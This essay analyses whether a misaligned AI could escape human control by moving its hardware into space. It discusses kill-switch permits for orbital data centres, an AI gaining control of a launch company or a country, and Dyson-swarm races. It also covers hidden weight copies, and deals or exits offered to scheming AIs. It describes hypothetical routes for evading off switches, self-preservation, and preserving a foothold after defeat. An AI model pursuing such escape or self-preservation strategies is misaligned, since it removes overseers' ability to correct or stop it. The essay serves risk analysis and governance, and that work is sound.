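However, an enemy could do the same by jamming. At its worst, Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 blocked more than 80% of the data. A permit is a tiny message, so it might get through anyway, but a cautious operator would want each one to last for weeks. An AI that stopped obeying could then keep running until its permit expired. A government has to choose between a switch that jamming could trigger too easily and one that acts too late, and the right choice depends on how much harm it thinks an AI could do before the permit expires.

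The key would also be very valuable, because whoever held it could turn off a large part of the world's computing. Leicht warns against improvising such a system and leaving it with an unconstrained executive. Turyshev, writing about ordinary safety rather than rogue AI, suggests requiring two people or two separate authorities to approve the most serious commands, such as steering satellites out of orbit or replacing the main keys. This would make abuse harder, but an AI could then delay a command by holding up either approval.

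An AI that controlled the robotic arms that swap computing cartridges might be able to bypass the switch by wiring power around the controller. Satellites that nobody can repair would have no such arms, so the cheap design that gives an AI fewer resources to keep running would also be easier to switch off.

Adding a hardware switch to a satellite after launch would be close to impossible. Software is not much easier to change quickly, because satellites are often out of contact. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) recommends fixed, signed software partly for that reason. But satellites have short working lives, so if the FCC and its counterparts required a switch on everything launched after 2033, nearly all working satellites would have one by about 2038. A Chinese constellation would need its own rule, and an AI could prefer satellites from a country without one.

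Even a perfectly reliable off switch only helps if someone is willing to use it. An AI that planned to escape would have every reason to run its off-world data centre well first, and as long as its customers were satisfied, people on Earth would keep issuing permits and launching new chips to it.

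## An AI that controls one company or one country

An AI that runs a company's satellites still depends on the company, which can change its plans or replace the AI. The AI would have fewer people to satisfy if it directed the company itself, or a government with its own rockets. In either case it would control part of Earth's economy, including the means to reach space. The third premise of the counterargument is that an AI with enough industry and power to expand unopposed already controls much of Earth. Whether that is true depends on how much of the economy an AI would need to control to expand unopposed.

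### One company's share

"Much of Earth's industry" could mean a large share of world output, of launch capacity, or of the supplies a base needs. SpaceX's shares of these three differ greatly.

SpaceX launches most of what reaches orbit. According to its prospectus, it has launched more than 80% of all mass each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, Musk told investors that SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tonnes a year and the rest of the world's rockets about 300 (SpaceX, 2026), which would make SpaceX's share about 89%.

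SpaceX produces a tiny share of world output. It had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. At that quarterly rate, it would bring in about $58 billion a year, or about 0.05% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. This overstates its share, because revenue includes what SpaceX pays its suppliers. The company hopes for annual revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would still be less than 1% of world output.

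SpaceX has no comparable control over the supplies that would be hardest to replace at a base. It builds its own rockets and satellites, but Musk says its new data centres will use only Nvidia chips. PolicyRisk's *What Space Exploration Technologies Corp told the SEC could break it* adds that SpaceX buys its AI chips from a few vendors without long-term contracts, and that its chip suppliers rely on a small group of advanced plants.

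The launches for an off-world base would be well within such a company's means. If landing a tonne on the Moon takes four tonnes in low Earth orbit, as Metzger and colleagues estimate, launching NASA's 100-tonne seed would take about two months of SpaceX's current capacity. Supplying the base until it reached a million tonnes at 99% closure would take another 40,000 tonnes in low orbit, or 16 years of current launches. At today's price of about $1,500 a kilogram, those launches would cost $60 billion, roughly SpaceX's current annual revenue. Musk expects the much larger Starship to eventually carry over a million tonnes a year, enough to launch the 40,000 tonnes in two weeks. But Starship flew its first paying mission only in the third quarter of 2026, carrying 26 satellites.

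An AI could direct enough launch capacity for an escape while controlling only about 0.05% of the world economy. The third premise is therefore false if "much of Earth" means a large share of economic output. It could still be true if the AI had to overrule governments to keep the company running.

An AI might come to direct a company like this without a struggle if the managers got used to approving its recommendations. SpaceX already owns an AI developer, and Musk plans to train its next model, Grok 5, on all the data that SpaceX has produced, which he thinks will make it by far the best engineer. The glossary of SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, also describes a product called Macrohard, intended to create "a fully AI-operated software company", which would have no rockets itself but would share an owner with SpaceX's rocket business.

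### What others could do to stop the company

The American government could act fastest. SpaceX needs launch and re-entry licences from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio licences from the FCC and foreign regulators, and it must obey export controls. Moneywise notes that any of these can stall its operations. Falcon rockets also take off from government land in Florida and California, so the government could close those pads within hours. Starship's main base in Texas is private, but police could still reach it.

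Closing the pads would hurt the government too. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme and all five American flights to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). SpaceX won more than $6 billion in further government contracts in the second quarter of 2026. A government that grounded SpaceX would lose most of its access to orbit, so it would probably want strong evidence first. That evidence might be scattered across agencies. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, describes how the FCC handles radio spectrum, the Federal Aviation Administration monitors launches and several other agencies have smaller roles, without enough coordination.

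Launch customers have little leverage over SpaceX. Of the 1,040 tonnes that the company put into orbit in the first half of 2026, only 132 belonged to customers, according to The Primer Desk. Some of those customers are rivals with few alternatives. Tokos points out that the satellite internet companies OneWeb and Amazon Leo both rely on SpaceX launches. Computing customers have more leverage, since the AI division brought in 52% of revenue in the third quarter. Investors also have some, because SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter, more than its revenue. But SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so neither computing customers nor investors could stop the company quickly.

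Chip suppliers could immediately stop selling to SpaceX, but the chips it already had would keep working. An AI that foresaw a ban would stock up, and the company has an ordinary commercial reason to buy as many chips as it can.

Tokos also cites researchers who compare dependence on SpaceX with the chartered trading companies of the 17th century. The best known, the English East India Company, is a useful test of the third premise. By the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000 and ruled much of India, months from London by sea, yet it never controlled Britain. Parliament could still regulate it, and took away its territories in 1858. So a company can gain enormous power far away without first taking over its home country, but the home country may keep final authority over it for a very long time. The East India Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where Parliament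 could reach them, whereas an AI with a self-sufficient base off Earth would have left nothing behind that it needed.

### How one country might outgrow the rest

A country has more of what a base needs than a company does, and it issues its own licences. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* is about countries run by people, but its arguments help show how far an AI could get after taking over only one country.

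The essay's main argument is that growth will become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. At present, if two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output. A country that starts 50% ahead has a lead of 14 years at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both countries follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio of their outputs rises as growth speeds up. When output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

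This assumes that each country grows on its own resources. But countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away. He thinks the United States might reach that share through AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total. The comparison is weak, because Britain started from 1% and took four centuries.

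No country can make everything it needs, either. A country that cut off trade would have to rebuild whole industries, including the one that makes chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept the loss, because if a trade war cut everyone's output to a third, its share of world output would stay the same, and fast growth would soon make up for the damage.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and companies in the leading country would want to sell their inventions abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, so American AI systems might earn the most by helping factories in Germany build robots. To outgrow the world, the United States would have to block many profitable sales, which would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

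Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a country with superintelligent AI is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere will need months to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it will be obsolete. He thinks even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson answered that the engineers elsewhere would have AI too, perhaps six months behind or rented from the leader. Their views ended up closer, with the outcome depending on how large a lead in AI software becomes and how soon robots can build more robots.

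An AI that had taken over a country would have less trouble with coordination. Davidson says a small group could block the sales if it seized power with the help of obedient AI systems, and an AI in charge of the government and the main companies would be in much the same position. But other countries might go to war over it, an obstacle the essay sets aside.

Nuclear weapons limit how much power a country gains from having a larger economy. A critic at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither. Davidson replied that a sufficiently advanced country might eventually be able to disarm both, and that holdouts on Earth would own a negligible part of a civilisation that had spread through space. The second reply is good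 if the goal is to control the long-term future, but it assumes that the leader gets nearly all of space.

### A lead that space preserves, or one that it creates

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the rest by taking unowned resources, above all sunlight. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Whoever collected most of the remainder would have an economy that nobody on Earth could match.

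The argument depends on how actors divide up space. If each takes resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the Solar System, and its share does not change. Even then, space could make a temporary lead on Earth permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output thanks to better technology. Once its technology can't improve further, others catch up and the lead disappears. But if the country claims 90% of the Solar System before that happens, it keeps its lead. If the winner takes all, however, the country with 60% might end up with more than 90%. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

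In a standard model of contests, an actor with a share x of total strength wins a share xᵏ ÷ (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ) of the prize, where a higher k favours the leader more. With k = 1, the prize is divided in proportion to strength. With k = 2, an actor with 60% of the strength wins 69% of the prize. For that actor to win 90%, the race would have to reward small advantages heavily, with a k of about 5.4.

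A high k does not help an actor that starts small. If economic output decided the result, a company with 0.05% of world output would do even worse in a winner-takes-all contest than in a proportional one. If launch capacity decided it, SpaceX would do very well, because it would start with 89% of that capacity. Davidson's condition therefore supports the counterargument only as long as economic size determines who gets space. In the first years, rockets and machines that work in space might matter more.

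### Whether a single company could outgrow everyone

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It could get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips, or by lobbying governments and sabotaging competitors.

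The company would then need more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings, worth about $400 trillion, before its monopoly ended. It could not buy that much, but if it acquired $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. When Davidson wrote the appendix, he estimated that machines would take about a year to double after AI reached human level, so he thought this was unlikely.

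He later thought it more plausible, because the company could start the race with far better AI than he had assumed. He thinks a likelier case is a company with a six-month lead and $250 billion of equipment, which doubles in about a month at first and then faster. He would still bet against the company, and the arithmetic supports him. Six monthly doublings would bring the equipment to $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's $400 trillion. To reach that total in six months, the equipment would have to double every 17 days on average.

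Suppliers could also demand a large share of the gains. ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the company in second place. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around this by stealing ASML's data, hiring its staff or outbidding it for parts. Davidson doubts that theft would be enough, since some of the knowledge is on computers with no internet connection and some is only in people's heads.

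A company could fall far short of economic dominance and still be large enough to put an AI beyond anyone's reach in space. The launches for an off-world base might cost $60 billion, while outgrowing the world means going from $250 billion of equipment to $400 trillion, nearly 11 doublings.

### What a four-year head start is worth

Stone's model of a race to build a Dyson swarm is the most detailed argument that the first mover could take nearly everything. The builder uses solar power to mine asteroids and turns the material into more collectors. If this produces 80-fold growth over four years, a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up with a builder who started with $500 million.

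The largest companies and governments could afford the $40 billion. SpaceX expects to invest $35–40 billion in the last quarter of 2026 alone, and the sum would be less than 5% of what the United States spends on defence in a year. The figure is also based on the prices the pioneer paid. If most of the cost is launch, and launch prices fall from $1,500 to $200 a kilogram before the rival launches, the rival could catch up for a little over $5 billion.

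The early lead doesn't give the first mover much energy either. If it spent its entire $500 million on launch at today's price, it could put 333 tonnes into orbit. If all of this were solar collectors as heavy as the mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, and they turned a third of the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun into useful power, they would produce about 39 megawatts. Eighty times that is 3.1 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors. Collectors of only 100 grams per square metre would give about 120 gigawatts, still less than 1% of the power that humanity uses. Launching only collectors would also leave no money or mass for the mining machines.

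The swarm's energy would become overwhelming only much later. A complete swarm would collect about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Even a thousandth of one would collect about 19 billion times as much power as humanity uses, or 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stone's figure for a thousandth of a swarm, 700 million times Earth's energy, matches neither comparison. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every 7.6 months. At that pace, the builder with the heavier collectors would need about twelve years to match humanity's present power use. Stone's figures imply slower growth after the fourth year, since the area goes from 80 to only 150 times its original size in the fifth. Earth would therefore have more energy than the swarm for over a decade, though an escaped AI could make itself hard to destroy well before the swarm caught up.

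By the end of the race, Stone's first mover has about five times as much energy as the second, or 83% of their combined total, which is still short of a monopoly. Stone suggests that the first mover could use this lead to destroy its rival, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but is unsure how it would do so. In the model, nobody fights until then. That assumption might be reasonable for competing companies but not for governments that know they face a hostile AI.

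Stone also points out that one builder could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Rivals would move inwards until their collectors overheated, and the builder with the most heat-resistant design would win. This could produce a single winner, but the winner might be a latecomer with better technology.

The calculation depends on a gap of several years. Kokotajlo replied to Stone that factions with the technology would not wait even one year to start. Limited launch capacity might still delay them, but only briefly. The rest of the world, launching 300 tonnes a year, would need 16 months to put the 400 tonnes for a lunar seed into orbit, while SpaceX would need two. If the seed doubled every 7.6 months, the 14-month difference would give SpaceX a lead of less than four to one, compared with 80 to one in Stone's example. The other countries would have to cooperate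 and launch nothing else to meet that 16-month schedule, but they could shorten it by building more rockets.

So dominating the launch market would not by itself give an AI an unbeatable lead. The AI might gain one if it were the only actor whose machines could copy themselves, or if nobody else realised that a race had begun.

### Growth on resources that nobody owns

Unlike conquest, expansion in space also does not have to take anything from anyone. Otto (2023) argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that building one safe AI would not be enough, because somebody could later build a dangerous one. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, replied that the safe AI could use its head start to build an industrial base on unclaimed resources in space. Any later AI would then have far fewer resources, even if its technology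 were just as good. The commenter added that this would not violate any state's sovereignty.

The commenter acknowledged that some might see it as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty unless other countries agreed to revise the treaty. The treaty forbids states from appropriating any part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Lawyers disagree about whether this rules out mining, and nobody has yet applied it to a factory that doubles every year. But states do not usually go to war over a disputed reading of a treaty when nobody has crossed their borders.

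Another participant in the discussion objected that people would not let even a safe AI do this. An industrial base more powerful than all of humanity would frighten them, whatever the developers said about the AI's values, so an AI that respected their wishes would have to wait, perhaps for a long time. The commenter answered that waiting might not be possible. A country whose industry grew explosively could soon disarm its nuclear rivals, so governments would have to either trust each other to hold back or expand as fast as they could.

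The commenter had a well-behaved AI in mind, but the plan would be just as useful to a misaligned one. A government in such a race would want its AI to expand quickly and would have little time to check the AI's goals. If the AI only appeared to be safe, it would gain a growing base off Earth with its government's full support. Rival governments would have reason to object, but there would be no invasion for them to respond to.

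An AI that had taken over a country with nuclear weapons and heavy rockets would be even harder to stop, because using force against it would risk a nuclear war. It could probably launch what it liked. North Korea, whose economy is a thousandth the size of America's, put satellites into orbit in 2012, 2016 and 2023 although UN Security Council resolutions forbade the launches, and nobody shot the rockets down. An AI that ruled such a country would have the power that the second premise requires, but it would not control most of Earth's industry, armed force or institutions.

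A defender of the counterargument could correctly reply that the disaster had still begun on Earth, with the loss of a whole country. But this conclusion is weaker than the original one, because people everywhere else would still govern themselves when the AI escaped. They could also refuse to sell it chips. Unless the AI had stockpiled enough chips or learned to make its own, this could keep its base from becoming self-sufficient, even if nobody dared to attack the launch pads.

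## Takeovers that fail or could be reversed

An AI that had taken over one country might later lose it. Other countries could invade, or refuse to sell it chips until its machines wore out. If the AI still had working hardware in space, it might still be a threat after losing the country.

Suppose an AI gains control of a nuclear-armed country in 2040 and loses it in 2043. It might then have nothing left in space, a foothold that needs supplies, or a self-sufficient base. It has not taken over Earth in any of these cases. If the surviving hardware later led to a catastrophe, it would have come about by a route other than a takeover of Earth, contrary to the counterargument that no such route exists.

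### Defeat with nothing left in space

Even an AI with no hardware off Earth could come back. In Gruetzemacher's framework, people defeat an AI in two steps. They first contain it so that it cannot act freely, then eliminate it before they turn the networks and data centres back on. If they skip the second step, they face the same threat again. In one of the paper's examples, the AI has divided its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among thousands of household devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the AI when reports show that people are becoming less vigilant. The AI would run slowly, but it would know why its first attempt failed.

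People could still stop the hidden copies, because the copies would be on machines that people own. They could keep the networks off, or replace all the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would make people almost completely confident that no copies were left, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the incident had come close to ending civilisation.

### Defeat with a foothold

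Replacing every computer on Earth would not remove a copy in orbit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A satellite could send it down in 38 minutes at 7 gigabits a second, Turyshev's estimate for a laser link to one ground station. An ordinary radio link of 100 megabits a second would take about two days. The AI would need an accomplice or a hacked station to receive the data, and enough chips on the ground to run the model. People would therefore have to guard their ground stations as well as their launch pads.

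The AI in the foothold would also have time to think. By the rough estimate that Binder uses, ten tonnes of servers could match more than 2,000 human brains. Even if nobody replaced failed chips, the servers would do about 9,000 brain-years of thinking in five years. The AI could use that time to look for weaknesses in Earth's defences, advise supporters on the ground, or offer one government help against another in exchange for a rocket full of spare parts. The embargo would fail if a single country with suitable rockets accepted.

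But if the embargo held, the threat would end on its own once the hardware stopped working, and people would only have to stay alert until then.

A stalemate on Earth would be more dangerous than the AI's defeat, because the AI might still have a launch site. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* describes how a stalemate could begin. A model called LLM-X does not trust itself to design a successor that shares its goals, so it flees to secure its own existence, and some commentators declare that humans are at war with a network of its agents. If such an AI held a small territory with rockets for ten years, its foothold in space would receive supplies throughout and might become self-sufficient. A ceasefire that left the AI free to launch could therefore harm people more than continued fighting.

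### Defeat with a self-sufficient base

A self-sufficient base could remain a threat indefinitely. Suppose the AI's surviving hardware has a 2% chance each year of leading to a lasting takeover. The total risk is then about 10% for a foothold that lasts five years and 87% for a base that lasts a century.

The yearly risk could change over time. If better defences halved it every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about one in three. The yearly risk would rise if the base grew faster than Earth's defences improved.

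They could also try to destroy the base, but they would find it hard to know whether they had succeeded. The main asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across, and an AI with one self-sufficient base could have built a second. After every unexplained disaster on Earth, people would have to ask whether the AI in space, a copy they had missed on the ground, or another country was responsible. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, even though the exercise did not include a base in space.

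### Whether defenders on Earth would eventually lose

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* gives the main argument that such a base would eventually win. In its scenario, the friendly AIs stay on Earth, and nobody has carried out a "pivotal act", a decisive step to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The hostile AI could fire a laser beam wider than Earth, or steer an asteroid large enough to cause extinction into the planet. Defenders on Earth could not stop such an attack or recover from it.

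The author makes the same argument about science. If a discovery could give an AI a decisive weapon, the defenders must do enough research to withstand anything the AI might invent. This is harder to plan for than a contest over resources, because people can measure how much sunlight they are leaving uncollected but not how many discoveries they have missed. The author suggests that these arguments might be reasons to pause AI development, carry out a pivotal act, or put friendly AIs under institutions that intend to expand into space and study science with military uses.

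The weapons would need large amounts of energy. A laser that doubled the light reaching Earth would need to deliver about 170,000 terawatts, or 8,500 times the power humanity uses. That is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the AI would need only a tiny fraction of a Dyson swarm. Building enough solar collectors would still take 20 years if the AI started with 39 megawatts, about what Stone's $500 million might put into orbit today, and doubled its capacity every 7.6 months. Changing the speed of a ten-kilometre asteroid by one kilometre a second would take about as much energy as humanity uses in a year.

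One reader objects that a cheap projectile from Earth could wreck a fragile structure in space. This is a good objection if the laser depends on a single giant mirror, but an AI could instead build the laser from thousands of separate units, so that each hit destroyed only one. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* similarly argues that today's constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards the defender.

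Earth would have a larger advantage against an asteroid. To make one miss, people would have to move its path by about the radius of the Earth. Changing its speed by two centimetres a second would do that ten years before impact, as would 20 centimetres a second one year before. The AI might have had to change the asteroid's speed by 50,000 times the smaller amount. If the AI had engines on the asteroid, it could correct the course afterwards, so people would have to destroy the engines first.

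The author answered that an AI could gather its resources further out, but distance would slow it down as well as protect it. Sunlight is 27 times weaker at Jupiter than at Earth, so an AI there would need 27 times the collector area for the same power, unless it had nuclear reactors. The reader had already conceded that Earth's early advantage would not last, because a Dyson swarm can produce far more energy than Earth. So neither disputes that the AI would win if people stayed on Earth and left it alone for long enough.

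Earth might also find its early advantage hard to use. *Colder war*, an essay about war in space, lists the conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, and the other side could neither block them nor see them coming in time to retaliate. An attack on an asteroid base would take months to arrive, and the AI might see it coming. People would also have to know where every base was.

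The weakest part of the essay's argument is its assumption that the defenders would stay on Earth. That might be reasonable if nobody had noticed the escape, but governments that had just fought a war against an AI would have a strong reason to follow it into space.

The AI could try to stop them by filling the orbits around Earth with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) puts the chance that debris destroys a rocket on its way out at about one in two million today. Satellites are in much more danger because they stay in orbit for years, while a rocket passes through the crowded region in about eight minutes. If a chain of collisions made space 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of launches would still get through. It would take around a million tons of debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, to make launches impossible without better shielding or ways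 to avoid the debris.

Forethought is somewhat more concerned that whoever establishes the first self-sustaining presence beyond Earth might then spread fine debris on purpose. An AI with a base on the Moon could be in that position. But fine debris soon falls back to Earth, so the AI would have to keep replacing it. Sending that much material from the Moon would take a large industry, and people could see where it came from.

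People might also be too weak to follow the AI for a while. If they had shut down power and factories to defeat it, they could spend the next ten years rebuilding, and the base might be easiest to destroy during those years. They would have to decide whether to trust other AIs to help them. It is unclear whether that help would be enough, since otto.barten concludes in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* that there is no consensus on whether defensive AIs could stop a hostile one.

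### Whether people could reverse a takeover at all

A base in space can make a takeover permanent only if people could otherwise have reversed it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

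One way to stop a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A global effect would probably require hundreds of explosions, and buildings would protect many of the computers inside them. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Another option is to shut down the internet. That could slow the AI's spread, but the network has so many alternative routes that some connections would survive, including satellite links. A third is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this option relatively more promising but highly speculative, and a program capable of defeating the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

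Nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown and a program that hunts the AI would all do little against hardware far from Earth. The explosions could damage satellites in low orbit, as an American test did in 1962, but not a base on the Moon. The shutdown would cut some of the AI's links to the ground but leave its machines in space running. The hunting program could reach a base only over a data link, and the AI could switch off its receivers.

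These options also assume that people still control the nuclear weapons and much of the network. An AI that had completed a takeover would control both. People might have a better chance before the takeover is complete, but they could easily act too late. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

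A takeover would be easiest to reverse while the AI still needed people to run its power stations, mines and chip plants. Those workers could strike, sabotage the machines or do the work badly. They would lose that leverage once robots could do all of their work. A self-sufficient base in space would also need robots that can do all the work, so by the time an AI could build one, it might no longer need human workers on Earth, and the takeover could already be close to permanent.

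This is a good reason to think space would make a takeover little more permanent, but it might not always hold. A base in space needs only enough robots to run one small industry, while an AI that ruled Earth might depend on millions of human workers for years after such a base became possible. People can also prepare ways to regain control. Gruetzemacher proposes robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from people, and power stations with physical off switches that no hacker can bypass. These measures could keep a takeover on Earth reversible for longer, but they would not affect robots the AI had built for itself in space.

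The risk that space adds therefore depends on what share of takeovers people could reverse if the AI had no access to it. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, access to space cut that share from 20% to 5% and added 1.5 percentage points to the risk of permanent loss. If people could reverse only 1% of takeovers to begin with, access to space could add at most 0.1 points. Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly treats an AI takeover as one of the outcomes after which decisions about how to govern space would matter much less.

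### Expansion after a completed takeover

An AI that took over Earth and stayed there would have all its hardware on one planet. It could collapse if a fault spread through every copy of its software, its copies fought one another, or an asteroid hit. If the chance of collapse were 0.1% a year, it would be 63% over a thousand years. Any people still alive might then regain control, but self-sufficient bases on other worlds would remove most of that chance, since the AI could return from any base that survived.

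The AI's position would become even safer as it spread to other stars. In *War in space*, Wiblin describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. The attacker must send weapons across millions of light years, using information that is millions of years old. A defender who has spread out and keeps moving is very hard to hit, and can deflect projectiles with much less energy than it took to launch them. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. The defender's advantage would be much smaller within the Solar System, where light crosses the distances involved in minutes or hours, and it does not protect a species that lives on a single planet with a predictable orbit.

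Expansion could also extend the harm beyond Earth, but how much depends on what the AI does there. If people could never have regained control, the takeover had already ended their chance to settle other galaxies, so an AI that filled those galaxies with idle machines would take nothing more from them. It would do further harm if it created minds that suffered or if it destroyed existing life there. Most of the victims might then live far from Earth and long after the takeover.

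## Whether a way off Earth makes an AI more or less likely to fight

An AI with a base in space that would survive a defeat on Earth has less to lose from a failed takeover, so it might attempt one at worse odds. But if people let an AI leave Earth, it might have less reason to fight. Access to space could therefore raise or lower the chance of a takeover on Earth, even if space is never a separate route to catastrophe.

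### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an AI can either fight for control of Earth or cooperate with people. Let p be its chance of winning, and let W, L and C be how much it values winning, losing and cooperating. The AI fights if pW + (1 − p)L > C, or equivalently if p > (C − L) ÷ (W − L).

In this invented example, winning a fight is worth 100 to the AI, losing is worth 0 and ordinary cooperation is worth 40. A reserve in space that survives defeat raises the value of losing to 20, and being allowed to leave Earth raises the value of cooperating to 60.

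| Chance of winning above which the AI fights | No reserve (L = 0) | Reserve (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperation (C = 40) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Permitted exit (C = 60) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The reserve makes the AI more willing to fight, and the exit makes it less willing. With both, the threshold is 0.50, so the exit has the larger effect in this example. In general, an AI with both is less willing to fight than an AI with neither only if C is above 40 + 0.6L, which is 52 when L, the value of the reserve, is 20.

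The reserve lowers the threshold because it benefits the AI only if it fights and loses. If the base were worth an extra 20 to the AI whether it won, lost or cooperated, the threshold would stay at 0.40.

The model leaves out the damage a war would do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model from political science in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides want. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of the prize, each can expect to get 40% of the original prize by fighting. Any settlement that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. Rational opponents may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep to a settlement.

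The invented numbers also depend on the AI believing the offer. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, the AI would prefer an exit worth 60 to ordinary cooperation worth 40 only if it thought people were more than two-thirds likely to keep their word. The model covers only the AI's decision, but people might attack first.

### Why leaving might replace fighting

A misaligned AI may expect very little from staying on Earth. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems are legally the property of the companies that make them, and a company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram one whose goals differ from its own. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. If winning is worth 100 to such an AI, losing is worth 0 and cooperating is worth only 5, it will fight when its chance of winning is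 just over 5%. An exit worth 60 would therefore change its decision far more than it would change the decision of an AI that people already treated well.

Giving an AI a way off Earth might also be cheap. The launches for a million-tonne lunar base would cost about $60 billion, roughly 2% of the world's annual military spending. A war could destroy the chip plants and launch sites that the AI would need to leave.

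A separate territory might also help limit a war. Goldstein argues that human enemies often hold back because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack, and because borders and coastlines give both sides an obvious place to stop. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems a state with its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A state on the Moon would have an even clearer boundary, but people could inspect one in Antarctica much more easily.

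### Deals with AI systems

The main published proposals for deals cover AIs that are still weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned AI with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either itself or through a successor that shares its goals. People would pay it to show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and help prevent takeovers by later AIs. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check what the AI had done. The AI could eventually spend the money on anything harmless, including self-copying space probes.

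A promise made in exchange for not fighting works best with weak AIs because they give up little by accepting it. An AI with a 1% chance of winning 100 expects 1 from fighting. If it thinks people have only a one-in-five chance of keeping their promise, a promise worth more than 5 is enough. An AI with a 40% chance of winning and the same doubts would need a promise worth more than 200, which is twice the value of winning. These figures assume that losing and being cheated are both worth nothing to the AI.

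Whether an AI would fight also depends on its goals. Some AIs might want only a limited amount of resources, or value each additional amount less than the last. One reader of *Making deals with early schemers* argues that people could persuade such an AI not to fight by offering it a tiny fraction of all future resources. An AI that always wants more would be harder to satisfy, but Redwood Research thinks it might still accept a deal while its chance of taking over was small.

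*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more cautious. It puts the chance of large and clearly recognisable gains from such deals at less than 80%, and points out that the people negotiating may not have the authority to offer what an AI wants. This is a particular problem for an exit into space, because an AI company cannot promise anyone an asteroid, and its government may not be able to either under the Outer Space Treaty.

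The same essay favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. People can quickly verify a security flaw that an AI reports, but they may not know for years whether the AI has kept a promise not to take over. The essay also warns that compensation is most likely to help an AI attempt a takeover if the AI can spend it freely and it gives the AI lasting influence. A self-sufficient base off Earth would be compensation of this kind.

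Checking on the AI after it left would be even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses an agreement between people in different galaxies about what each will run on their computers, and notes that very different computations may look the same from a distance. People watching a base on the Moon would have a similar problem. They might be able to measure how much power its computers used, but not tell whether the AI was designing telescopes or weapons.

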